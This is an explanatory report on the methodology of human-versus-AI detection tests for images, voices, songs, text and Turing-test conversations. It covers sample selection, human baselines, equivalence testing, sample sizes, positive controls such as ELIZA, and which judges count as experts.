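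Groh and colleagues tested deepfake detection with paired and single videos in separate experiments. In the paired experiment, each fake appeared beside its original, and 82% of participants who saw at least ten pairs were right more than 65% of the time. In the single-video experiment, volunteers who saw at least ten videos were right 72% of the time, which would correspond to about 80% in pairs. The experiments used different videos, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the format. Seeing a fake beside its own original is also unusually helpful, because changes such as a moustache added to a clean-shaven man are the only differences between the two videos.

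Reference material can help judges less than one might expect. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), judges improved only a little when given additional real photographs for comparison.

For conversations, organisers must also decide whether the judge asks the questions or reads someone else's transcript. Rathi and colleagues had 50 students read transcripts of the games described above. The readers were right 60% of the time, against 64% for the students who had asked the questions, a difference that was not significant. An earlier version of the study had found a gap of 16 percentage points, but its readers and questioners came from different populations. Transcripts let many judges assess the same conversation, which makes a test cheaper. But judges who read transcripts can't follow up a suspicious answer,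 and that matters most for judges who know what to ask.

### Which AI outputs the judges see

*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) raises the question of whether researchers should sample a model's output at random or select it. Random samples show what a user gets on a typical attempt, while selected ones show what a careful user can get, which may be closer to what a milestone about AI capability means.

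The choice of samples can change the result a lot. Suppose judges can tell a system's clips from human ones with a d' of 1, and half of the variation in how artificial a clip sounds comes from the clip and half from the listener. Judges would pick out a random AI clip in 76% of pairs. If an editor who could judge perfectly how human each clip sounds chose the best of every three, the rate would fall to about 62%. With the best of ten it would be about 47%, so a model that easily fails the test with random clips would pass it.

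Selecting the best samples can be fair, because human work is selected too. A voice actor, for example, records several takes and a producer keeps the best one. A fair rule gives both sides the same number of attempts and the same kind of editor. Selecting a system is different from selecting its outputs. Jones and Bergen tried seven language models and five prompts in a preliminary study, then used the best in the main test, where they counted new games. Their result therefore describes the best system they could find, but they did not filter its conversations.

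Selection can also make the AI look worse. Josephs and colleagues removed deepfakes with gross flaws, to match what people would plausibly share online, but they also removed any they could not tell from the original. This was reasonable for a study of viewing conditions, but the set could not have supported a claim that deepfakes are indistinguishable, however good the technology was. *Is this real?* surveys earlier work and reports accuracies for deepfake videos from 58% to 89%. Differences in how researchers chose their videos could explain part of that range.

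If people edit AI output before judges see it, the test measures their editing as well as the AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw pairs of AI-assisted texts, one by a writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 pairs. The researchers had predicted this because they expected warned writers to edit more carefully. The effect is small, but it is 4 points above chance, and a 55% limit allows only 5. Resolution criteria should therefore state whether a person may edit, arrange or correct the output, and for how long.

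### Length and quality

Longer samples generally give judges more evidence. If each part of a recording provides independent evidence, d' grows with the square root of the length. A voice with a d' of 0.25 over 10 seconds, which gives 57% accuracy in pairs, would have a d' of 0.5 over 40 seconds and 1 over 160 seconds, which gives 76% accuracy. Real recordings are repetitive, so the gain will usually be smaller. Judges may also stop paying attention. In the main condition of the study by Josephs and colleagues, the typical judge answered after 2.8 seconds of a 12-second video, and cutting the videos to 2 seconds lowered d' only from 1.29 to 1.04.

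Josephs and colleagues also blurred videos with heavy compression. The share of fakes that judges caught fell from 73% to 66%, and the share of real videos they called fake rose from 28% to 40%, so poor quality hid flaws in the fakes and made real videos look suspicious. If only one kind of item is compressed, judges may respond to the compression instead of to signs of AI. A voice test should therefore use the same file format and loudness for both recordings, with similar background noise.

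Matching can extend to editing the samples. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* removed statements that revealed whether their source was human or AI, then corrected typing and grammar errors in the human ones. Raters compared decisions made in the same situation and earned a bonus for a correct answer. This cleaning narrows the question to whether the content of the statements differs. It suits a milestone about reasoning or style, but not a test of whether a chatbot can pass as a person typing, because there the AI has to imitate typing errors too.

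### The AI art test of 2024

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander had about 11,000 readers sort 50 pictures into human art and AI images. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%. Alexander chose the pictures by hand and describes his choices in detail, so readers can see what kinds of pictures the score applies to.

Alexander discarded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided most pictures in the recognisable house style of the image generator DALL-E. For the human images, Alexander favoured prestigious works and left out kinds of picture that AI did badly at the time, such as complicated wrestling poses and pop art, as well as most pictures with legible text. Both choices made the test harder. Alexander concludes that most people struggle to identify AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, and adds that everyday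 images often contain the clues that the test left out.

The AI sample was also narrow. Two hobbyists who read the blog made 17 of the 26 AI pictures, according to the list of sources, so the result depends heavily on their skill and taste. Viewers could also recognise some of the human pictures. A few people correctly identified a painting of an angelic woman as human because its uniforms bore accurate symbols from the game Warhammer, and Alexander would have disqualified it for that reason.

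Participants relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. After adjustment for the true mix of AI and human pictures in each style, they judged 75% of nineteenth-century-style pictures to be human but only 31% of digital ones. Most judged the only human Impressionist picture, a Gauguin, to be AI and the other Impressionist pictures to be human. An organiser can prevent this bias from affecting the score by pairing each AI picture with a human one in the same style. Including equal numbers of AI and human pictures in the whole test is not enough, because one style may still contain mostly AI pictures and another mostly human ones.

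Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right, which is close to impossible by luck even with 11,000 participants. So although the test supports the claim that a typical blog reader had great difficulty telling hand-picked AI art from human art in 2024, it also shows that some people could.

### The human comparison and the human-human baseline

An AI can also stand out by being better than the human work it is compared with. At Reading, the GPT-4 scripts earned grades about half a classification band above those of real students, and markers were supposed to treat a suspiciously good answer as one of the signs of AI use. An expert might easily tell a polished AI narration from a bored amateur's reading but find it much harder to tell from a professional's. The test should therefore state how skilled the people producing the human samples are, what they are paid and what they are trying to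 do.

The instructions given to the model and to the human participants also matter. GPT-4.5 was told to play a young, introverted person who used slang, but the people it competed against received no such instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they had played the same role.

They also point out that if two real people competed, one might seem more human than the other. A test therefore needs a *human-human baseline*, a measure of how well judges separate the work of two people under the same conditions. Turing's game between a man and a woman served this purpose. In a modern three-party test, some rounds would have two human partners, and the judges would still have to name one as the AI. The average share of wins across all the people in such rounds must be 50%, but individuals could be far above or below it. If some people won 73% of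 their rounds, GPT-4.5's score would be within the normal human range.

Same-different and triangle tests need this baseline most. Listeners can hear that two voice actors are different people, so a triangle test with an AI voice and one actor would show a difference even if the AI were perfect. If listeners find the odd recording in 90% of triangles with an AI and an actor, and also in 90% of triangles with two actors, they have shown only that they can tell speakers apart. A test that uses several AI voices and several actors, and asks which recordings are AI, would avoid this problem.

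The song milestone, by contrast, requires a song to pass as Taylor Swift's, and a song can sound entirely human without sounding like her. Listeners also disagree about what she sounds like and may reject a genuine new song that departs from her earlier albums. A test therefore needs songs by a skilled human imitator as a baseline, in addition to AI songs and unreleased Swift songs.

Suppose listeners accept 80% of the real songs as Swift's, 60% of the AI songs and 45% of the imitator's. Then d' is 0.59 between real and AI songs and 0.97 between real and imitated songs. The AI has beaten the human imitator, but listeners could still pick out the real song about 66% of the time when each is paired with an AI song. The milestone is therefore unmet as literally worded, but it has been met if the intent was only that AI should imitate Swift as well as a talented person can.

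Human imitations can fool experts too. Sumner's *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art* compares the AI art test with works by Rembrandt's followers, which can still deceive experts, and with Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers. The forgeries deceived experts at the time, but Sumner finds them easy to spot today. A baseline for how often human imitations fool experts can therefore go out of date as judges learn, so the organisers of a test need to measure it with the same judges who assess the AI.

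## How much evidence it takes to show that judges cannot tell

Researchers often report that judges could not tell AI from human work when the judges' score was "not significantly different from chance". A significance test gives the probability that judges who guess would score at least as far from 50% as the actual judges did. If that probability is below 5%, researchers conventionally conclude that the judges were not guessing. If it is higher, either the judges were guessing or the test was too small to detect their skill. With 20 pairs, for example, judges need at least 15 right answers to score significantly above chance. Judges whose long-run score is 65% will fall short of that in about three tests out of four.

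Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count this mistake among the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from a single psychology journal, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

The three-party Turing tests by Jones and Bergen contain an example. Besides GPT-4.5, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same persona. Undergraduates took it for the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. This was not significantly below 50%, so Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of long-run rates that fit the data, is

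0.454 ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108)

or about 36% to 55%. The undergraduates' own long-run accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 64%. Judges who score 64% in pairs have a d' of about 0.5, so the result fits blind guessing but also fits a modest, real ability to spot the machine.

### Equivalence testing

No experiment can show that judges' long-run accuracy is exactly 50%, but a large enough one can show that it is close. The organisers choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest departure from chance that they will treat as no difference. If the margin is five points, they run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that long-run accuracy is 55% or higher and one of the hypothesis that it is 45% or lower. The AI passes only if they can reject both hypotheses, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%.

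The undergraduates identified Llama correctly in 59 of 108 games, an accuracy of 54.6% with a 90% interval from 46.8% to 62.5%. This rules out an accuracy of 45% but not 55%, and a pass with a five-point margin requires ruling out both. Even an exact 54–54 split would have failed, because its interval runs from 42% to 58%. With fewer than 271 judgements, no result can pass at this margin. An organiser who wants the AI to pass therefore gains nothing from a small test, whereas under the "not significant" rule a small test is the easiest way to get a pass.

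Lakens distinguishes four outcomes when researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. The table shows one example of each for a five-point margin. The last row is the Llama result, and the others are invented.

| Judgements | Correct | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 51% | 48.5–53.5% | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 53% | 51.7–54.3% | Yes | Yes |
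| 400 | 60% | 56.0–64.0% | Yes | No |
| 108 | 54.6% | 46.8–62.5% | No | Not shown |

If the judges get 53% of 4,000 judgements right, they have a real ability to tell AI output from human work, but the organisers agreed beforehand that an ability this small would not count.

If a milestone only requires judges to be right "at most 55%" of the time, the test against 55% is enough. The milestone should also specify a confidence level. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a 95% confidence interval should fit inside the margin, which is stricter than the usual 90%.

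Forecasters may prefer a probability to a yes-or-no verdict. Bayesian methods, which Lakens mentions as an alternative, can provide one. If every long-run accuracy was equally likely before the test, the Llama result implies about a 52% chance that the undergraduates' accuracy lies between 45% and 55%, and about a 46% chance that it is above 55%.

### How many judgements a test needs

The *power* of an equivalence test is the probability that it passes an AI that deserves to pass. If judges' true accuracy is 50% and the margin is Δ, the number of independent judgements needed for 80% power is approximately:

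n = [z(0.95) + z(0.90)]² × 0.25 / Δ²

Here z(0.95), or 1.645, comes from the 5% error rate in each test, and z(0.90), or 1.282, comes from the 20% chance of failure, half of it at each end of the margin. The 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer from a judge who guesses. For a margin of 0.05, this gives 857 judgements. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces z(0.90) with z(0.95) and increases the number to 1,083.

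| Margin | Highest accuracy allowed | d' at that accuracy | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52% | 0.07 | 5,353 | 6,764 |
| 3 points | 53% | 0.11 | 2,379 | 3,007 |
| 5 points | 55% | 0.18 | 857 | 1,083 |
| 10 points | 60% | 0.36 | 215 | 271 |

These are best cases because they assume an AI that is exactly indistinguishable. If judges' true accuracy is 52%, the AI should still pass under a five-point margin, but it would pass a test with 857 judgements only 54% of the time. Restoring 80% power would take about 1,700 judgements.

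In a yes/no test with equal numbers of AI and human items, an accuracy of 55% means that the fooling rate is 10 percentage points below the share of human items that judges call human. Lakens's tables imply that a 10-point margin requires about 430 judgements of AI items and 430 of human items, the same total as for pairs.

### Choosing the margin

A narrow margin requires a large sample, which tempts organisers to choose a wider margin that fits their budget. Lakens accepts this as a fallback in psychology when neither theory nor practical costs determine which effects matter. Researchers can then set the margin at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, and anyone who cares about smaller effects can run a larger study. The European Medicines Agency rejects the practice for drug trials and wants sponsors to admit that they cannot show equivalence to the expected standard.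 The agency's rule suits milestones better, because the margin is part of what a milestone means and forecasters need to know it before anyone has a budget for the test.

A good margin has a practical meaning. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 9 mm difference on a 100 mm pain scale, the point where patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". A margin for AI detection can also have a practical meaning. If judges notice a conclusive giveaway in some pairs and guess in the rest, 55% accuracy means that 10% of pairs contain a giveaway. That might be acceptable for a single short phone message, but a listener to a ten-hour audiobook would soon hear one, so an audiobook milestone needs a narrower margin or much longer clips.

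Drug regulators also cap the margin. When a trial compares a new drug with an established one, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration limits the margin to the benefit that the established drug reliably has over a placebo, because with a wider margin a useless drug could pass. By the same logic, if judges pick out an obviously robotic voice in only 60% of pairs, a 10-point margin is too wide, because the robotic voice would be on the edge of passing.

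Food companies have to choose a margin when they change a supplier or recipe and hope customers will not notice. Under ISO 4120, the international standard for triangle tests, they decide beforehand what share of tasters may truly perceive the difference, and assume that everyone else is guessing. If the limit is 20%, tasters may be right in up to 47% of triangles (20% plus a third of the remaining 80%). In pairs, the same limit would allow 60%, which is 10 points above chance, twice what a five-point margin allows.

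Engineers who test audio codecs, the software that compresses sound, rate the size of a flaw as well as whether listeners can hear it. Under the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BS.1116, trained listeners compare a known original with two unlabelled versions, one of them a hidden copy of the original. They grade both on a scale where 5 means any flaw is imperceptible and 4 means it is perceptible but not annoying. A codec that averages half a grade below the hidden original might be good enough for radio, but listeners can evidently hear the difference at least some of the time. A milestone that uses the words "can't be distinguished" therefore needs a margin based on how often judges detect a difference rather than how much it annoys them.

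### Repeated judges and repeated items

The sample sizes above count independent judgements. Twenty judgements by one person are not independent, because a perceptive judge tends to do well on all of them and a poor one tends to do badly. If each judge makes m judgements, the *design effect* shows how many times more judgements the test needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how much more alike two judgements are when they come from the same judge rather than from different judges. When average accuracy is near 50%, ρ is roughly the variance of the judges' long-run scores divided by 0.25.

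Suppose 50 judges each assess 20 pairs, and their long-run scores have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Then ρ is about 0.05 and the design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 judgements carry as much information as 513 independent ones. For a five-point margin, power drops from 87% to 46%. Ignoring the correlation between each judge's answers is worse, because it makes the calculated interval too narrow, so an AI that judges truly identify 55% of the time would pass about 12% of such tests instead of 5%.

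Extra trials per judge soon stop helping, because one judge's assessments never count for more than 1/ρ independent judgements, or 20 in this example. Ten such judges can supply at most 200, too few to pass a five-point margin. Jones and Bergen avoided most of this problem in their five-minute games, where each judge met a given AI no more than once.

The same formula applies to items, with m as the number of judgements per item. Scott Alexander's AI art test had about 11,000 participants but only 50 pictures. If accuracy varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 50 pictures estimates accuracy on similar pictures with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, and adding participants would not reduce it.

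When many judges assess the same items, analysts can handle both kinds of repetition with a *mixed model*. For judge i and item j, it has the form:

log-odds of a correct answer = μ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here μ is the average level, uᵢ is how much better or worse judge i is than average, and vⱼ is how much easier or harder item j is than average. The model treats the judges and items as random samples from larger populations and estimates how much each varies. The interval for average accuracy then reflects what might happen with new judges and items, and the organisers can compare it with the margin. In paired choice, the AI item and the human item may each need their own term. A model fitted to only five or ten items cannot estimate their variation well, so the test still needs many items.

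Judges from different populations are not interchangeable, even in a mixed model. Paid participants from the online platform Prolific took Llama for the human in 65% of games, while undergraduates did so in 45%. The combined figure was 56%, which describes neither group. If three-quarters of the judges had been undergraduates, the average would have been almost exactly 50%, and organisers running a large enough test could have declared Llama indistinguishable even though the Prolific participants were far from chance. Organisers who recruit from several populations should apply the margin to each population separately.

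### Positive controls and the ELIZA dispute

A large sample does not help if the judges are not trying. Suppose attentive judges would be right 60% of the time, but half of all answers come from people who click at random. The score will be 55%, and more judgements will only measure that diluted score more precisely.

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its *assay sensitivity*. The European Medicines Agency explains that a trial without it makes treatments look more alike than they are, so careless work makes a false finding of equivalence more likely. The FDA guidance adds that sponsors who want to show no difference have less incentive to prevent carelessness. A company that hopes its synthetic voice will pass as human has a similarly weak incentive when it recruits listeners. Where ethics allow, both regulators favour a trial with the new drug, the established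 drug and a placebo. If the established drug fails to beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected a difference between the two drugs either.

An AI item that is easy to identify can serve the same purpose as the placebo. It is a *positive control*, included to show that the judges and the test could have detected a difference. Jones and Bergen used the chatbot ELIZA, which judges took for the human in 31 of 133 five-minute games (23%) and 16 of 95 fifteen-minute games (17%). Both rates are far below half, and Jones and Bergen conclude that the test was sensitive enough to detect a machine.

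Rahimov and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if about a quarter of judges cannot spot such a simple program, something is wrong with the test. They point out that judges took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for being right. Conversations were also short, with a median of 8 messages compared with 14 in their own experiment.

Jones and Bergen reply in part with the judges' reasons. Many who chose ELIZA as the human thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so they had paid attention but were wrong about how an AI behaves.

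The ELIZA result does show that most judges were not guessing. But judges separated ELIZA from people with a d' of about 1, while a five-point margin corresponds to a d' of 0.18, and a test that detects the large difference may still miss the small one. If ELIZA were obvious to every attentive judge, 77% accuracy would imply that 47% of the answers were guesses. A true accuracy of 60% against a better AI would then be measured as about 55%. The judges' stated reasons suggest that fewer of them were guessing, so this estimate is closer to a worst case. Guessing also can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because guessing moves scores towards 50%, not past it.

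Rahimov and colleagues ran their own paired test with a quiz and a bonus that doubled the judges' pay. Judges identified the AI in 27 of 29 games, and in 22 of 31 when the AI had instructions to act human. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, while the Llama in Jones and Bergen's test has 405 billion. The two tests did not share a control such as ELIZA, so the higher scores could reflect better judges or a weaker model. The sample was also small, and the 95% interval for 22 out of 31 is 53% to 84%.

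A test is more informative if it includes a control that is harder to detect. Some listening tests for audio codecs include deliberately degraded recordings, such as versions without the high frequencies. A voice test could use an obviously synthetic voice to check attention, plus a subtler one that attentive listeners had earlier identified in about 60% of pairs. Around 150 independent judgements of the subtler voice would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% success rate. If the judges failed to identify that voice, their failure to identify the main AI would be only weak evidence that it is indistinguishable from a human.

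A control that is obviously a machine, such as ELIZA, can also mislead judges. Rahimov and colleagues worry that a judge who has just identified one AI will expect the next to behave the same way. After ELIZA, a fluent chatbot may seem human by contrast. Organisers can check for this by having some judges meet the control last.

### Preregistration and stopping rules

Organisers who choose the margin after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the verdict they want. *Preregistration*, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, prevents this. The plan should state the margin, the number of judges and items, the statistical model and the grounds for excluding anyone. It should also state what score on the positive control would invalidate the test.

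Jones and Bergen preregistered all three studies, so readers can check that they did not change their criterion afterwards. But preregistration does not make a criterion sound, and theirs was a win rate not significantly below chance, which the 108 undergraduate games could meet without showing equivalence.

The plan also needs a stopping rule. Suppose judges' true accuracy is 55%, so the AI should pass a test with a five-point margin only 5% of the time. If the organisers plan 2,000 judgements but check after every 400 and stop as soon as the AI passes, its chance of passing rises above 10%. They can check early if they divide the 5% error rate among the checks. With five checks, each one-sided test would use a 1% level, so a 98% interval would have to fit inside the margin each time.

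Testing many systems causes the same problem. If judges can identify each of ten AI entrants exactly 55% of the time, and each entrant has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A milestone that counts as met when any one system passes therefore needs a stricter test as the number of entrants grows, or a second test of the winner with new judges and new items.

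## Who counts as an expert judge

The voice-actor milestone requires "an expert listener", and three kinds of expertise could qualify someone. Voice actors and novelists are experts at making the work. Editors, audio engineers and, for medical scans, radiologists are experts at assessing it. Other people are experts at recognising AI output because they use or study the systems that produce it. One person can have all three kinds of expertise, but some kinds help more than others in detecting AI output.

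### The Loebner contest of 1991

The organisers of the first Loebner Prize contest, an early attempt to hold a real Turing test, avoided judges who knew about computers. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994), a referee at the contest, describes how they advertised the job in a newspaper, asking for little beyond typing ability, then interviewed applicants and chose ten with "no special expertise in computer science". They thought no program of the time could survive a full Turing test, so they also limited each conversation to one topic and told judges not to use "trickery or guile".

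Each judge chatted for about seven minutes with each of eight hidden partners, six programs and two people. The judge then ranked the eight from least to most human-like and marked which ones they thought were people. The two people ranked highest on average, but five of the ten judges thought the winning program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", was human. Overall, judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, for a machine when she answered questions about Shakespeare. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about the subject.

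According to Shieber, computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. The programs used tricks familiar from ELIZA, such as repeating the judge's own sentence with the pronouns swapped. A Shakespeare scholar might have missed those tricks but would not have found Clay's knowledge suspicious, so the two kinds of expertise help judges avoid different mistakes.

Knowing the subject does not always help judges recognize a program. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. Shieber notes the usual explanation that real paranoid patients also give unresponsive answers. Because of their training, the psychiatrists could attribute the program's failures to paranoia.

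### People who make or assess the work

Artists detect AI images better than the public does. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) showed each participant 20 pictures from a collection of human art and AI images. Professional artists were right 75% of the time and lay participants 59%. Thirteen especially prominent artists reached 83%. Part of the gap may come from effort, because the lay participants were paid online workers while the professionals were volunteers who spent longer on each picture.

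The artists' comments show that their training mattered too. One AI watercolour had white marks on top of dark paint, which an artist would know is physically impossible because watercolour is transparent. The same attention to detail sometimes misled the prominent artists, who wrongly called 21% of human pictures AI. In one picture of a moonlit bedroom, the human painter had carelessly put the shadow of a window latch slightly out of place, and the artists took this for an AI error.

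Professional translators helped overturn a 2018 claim by Microsoft researchers that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. The researchers had based the claim on scores from bilingual crowd workers, which did not differ significantly between the system and human translators. For *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank the same translations. On articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals ranked the human translations significantly higher than Microsoft's. The bilingual researchers' rankings showed no significant difference, even though they made more comparisons.

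Expertise only partly explains the reversal. About half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and its system did as well as the human translators on those. The judges were also rating quality rather than identifying which translation came from a machine, although a consistent difference in quality would help them tell.

The bilingual researchers counted as non-experts here, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that earlier studies had called such people experts. A milestone that calls for "expert" judges without defining the term could therefore be met or missed depending on which convention the organisers follow.

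Even the right experts need to see enough of the work to judge it. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators which of two translations better expressed the meaning of the original. Excluding ties, the translators preferred the human version for 104 of 178 whole articles, significantly more than half, but for only 86 of 189 single sentences, which was not significantly different from half. In one article, the machine had translated the name of an app in three different ways, an error that no translator could notice from a single sentence.

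The evidence for voices is thinner. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three forensic examiners who routinely compared speakers' voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. The examiners heard Czech sentences, some genuine and some cloned with the commercial service ElevenLabs. Examiner A accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 cloned ones. Examiner B caught all 16 cloned sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic.

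If we pool the examiners' answers, d' is 0.72. Calculated separately, with the usual correction for extreme rates, it is about 1.2 for Examiner A and 1.4 for Examiner B. These values are rough because the sentences came from only four speakers, but they show that pooling judges with opposite biases can greatly understate their skill. Organisers should calculate d' for each judge before averaging.

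The examiners also judged English recordings that 82 lay listeners had heard in a companion study. Malinka and colleagues compare the groups by F1 score, which combines the share of fakes that were caught with the share of recordings called fake that really were, and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The examiners did much better on recordings made entirely with ElevenLabs (0.79 against 0.48) but only slightly better on those from an older system, YourTTS (0.97 against 0.92). They did worse when YourTTS had produced just one sentence of an otherwise genuine recording (0.68 against 0.90). Forensic examiners normally judge whether two recordings have the same speaker, not whether a recording is synthetic, and a good clone is designed to sound like the same speaker.

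Results for musicians are mixed. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) asked 308 listeners to pick out the AI song in each pair. In their statistical model, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly as those who had played for less than a year. Formal musical education did not help. Oehler, Oldach and Zwißler (2025) found that musical sophistication, measured by a standard index, had no significant effect on detecting AI songs.

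Musical training also helped little in Chang and Jing (2026), *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*. In the study, 71 musically trained listeners judged whether short melodies were by a composer, an AI or both together. They correctly identified 45% of the composer's melodies, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and were close to chance on the other two types. The study had no untrained listeners for comparison, and its AI had been trained on the same composer's songs. The melodies also lacked the vocals and production that could help listeners recognise an AI song.

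None of these experiments tested voice actors or audio engineers on AI voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that audio engineers, musicians and phoneticians may do better than the listeners in its study, but did not test this.

### People who know AI output

The best human detectors of AI text in these studies are people who work with it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first gave five freelancers 60 nonfiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four scored close to chance. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar habits, who all did about as well. This is better evidence than picking out the top scorers would have been, because the researchers chose the new judges for their background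 before seeing their results.

The table compares these judges with the artists. The d' values are calculated from the reported rates.

| Study | Judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Organic or Diffused*, pictures | 177 lay participants | 59% | 41% | 0.47 |
| | 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 1.38 |
| | 13 prominent artists | 85% | 21% | 1.87 |
| Russell and colleagues, articles | 4 people who did not use AI for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.13 |
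| | 5 people who often did | 93% | 4% | 3.2 |

Readers who did badly treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experts knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also noticed formulaic structure. They used AI for tasks like editing and copywriting, so general skill with text may explain part of their success.

Familiarity with AI music services also helped in the song study by Figueiredo and colleagues, multiplying the odds of a right answer by about 2.4. The effect was smaller for speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes a public online game with 1,768 players, in which people who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills were about 4 percentage points more accurate than everyone else.

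The three-party test of GPT-4.5 showed no such advantage. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the first version of that study, reports that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect on judges' accuracy. But each participant judged only four games, so luck alone gives one judge's score a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. The survey also measured chatbot use in general, and the kind of use may matter more than the amount. Some of the freelancers who did badly in the article study used language models, but not for writing.

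### Training, and how quickly skill goes out of date

Short training has small and uneven effects. In the speech game, players learned after every clip whether they had been right. Müller and Choong report that accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, and that it stopped improving after about 20. Some of this rise may be due to weaker players quitting sooner.

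Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, trained 30 people with about 12 minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". For the best voice clones, d' rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The rise was not significant, though a study of this size could miss a modest gain. Listeners became more inclined to answer "AI" overall, possibly because two-thirds of the training recordings were AI. Their brain activity differed between human and AI speech only after the training, so they may have registered differences that they could not yet use.

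Training helped more with faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some participants first had five minutes of training, which pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and included ten practice faces with feedback. The table shows how often each group picked out the AI face in a pair.

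| Group | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants | 42% | 48% |

Ordinary participants without training scored below chance because AI faces looked more real to them than real ones. Training mostly removed that mistake. If the AI passes when judges score between 45% and 55%, it would fail with the untrained participants and pass with the trained ones, even though the trained ones were more accurate.

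These skills can go out of date with a single new model. One of the five expert readers caught 87%, 100% and 93% of AI articles in the first three rounds. In the fourth, Russell and colleagues switched to o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and this reader caught only 17%. In the last round, they also instructed o1-Pro to make its articles seem human, and the reader caught none. The reader had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human writer. The other four still caught at least 87% in both rounds, but o1-Pro has long been superseded, so even they would need a new test against current models.

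Experts also did worse on newer generators in other media. In English, the two forensic examiners caught 94% of sentences from YourTTS, released in 2022, but 65% from the 2024 ElevenLabs system. The 13 prominent artists caught 87% or more of the images from four generators but only 65% from Adobe's newer Firefly, though that figure is probably based on about two dozen judgements. Super-recognisers had beaten chance on faces from an earlier generator, but without training they did not do significantly better than chance on its successor. The AI song study was already out of date when it was published because, as Scientific American reported, the music service Suno had a more advanced model by then.

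### The average expert, a panel or any expert

"An expert cannot tell" could refer to the average expert, the majority vote of a panel, or every expert. If 10% of experts always identify the AI output in a pair and the rest guess, the average score is 55%. The AI then just meets a 55% limit for the average expert but clearly fails if every expert must be within that limit.

The panel's verdict depends on who is on it. The majority vote of five experts is right 50% of the time if all five are guessing, 69% if one of them always knows the answer and 88% if two do. If one expert in ten always knows the answer and the organisers pick the panel at random, 59% of panels will consist entirely of guessers.

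Majority voting also makes a panel more accurate than its members if they are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong. If five judges make their errors independently, their majority is right 84% of the time when each judge is right 70% of the time, but 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Judges who rely on the same clues tend to make the same errors, so real panels usually gain less. The panel of expert readers gained a lot because its members had different weaknesses. Individually they were right about 91% of the time, but their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, since the other four usually outvoted the reader who could not recognise o1-Pro.

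Whether a milestone should require AI to fool the average expert or every expert depends on its purpose. If the question is whether a studio could replace a voice actor without its clients noticing, the average expert matters most. A court that needs to know whether a recording is genuine can call the best expert available, so a milestone for that purpose should require the AI to fool every expert.

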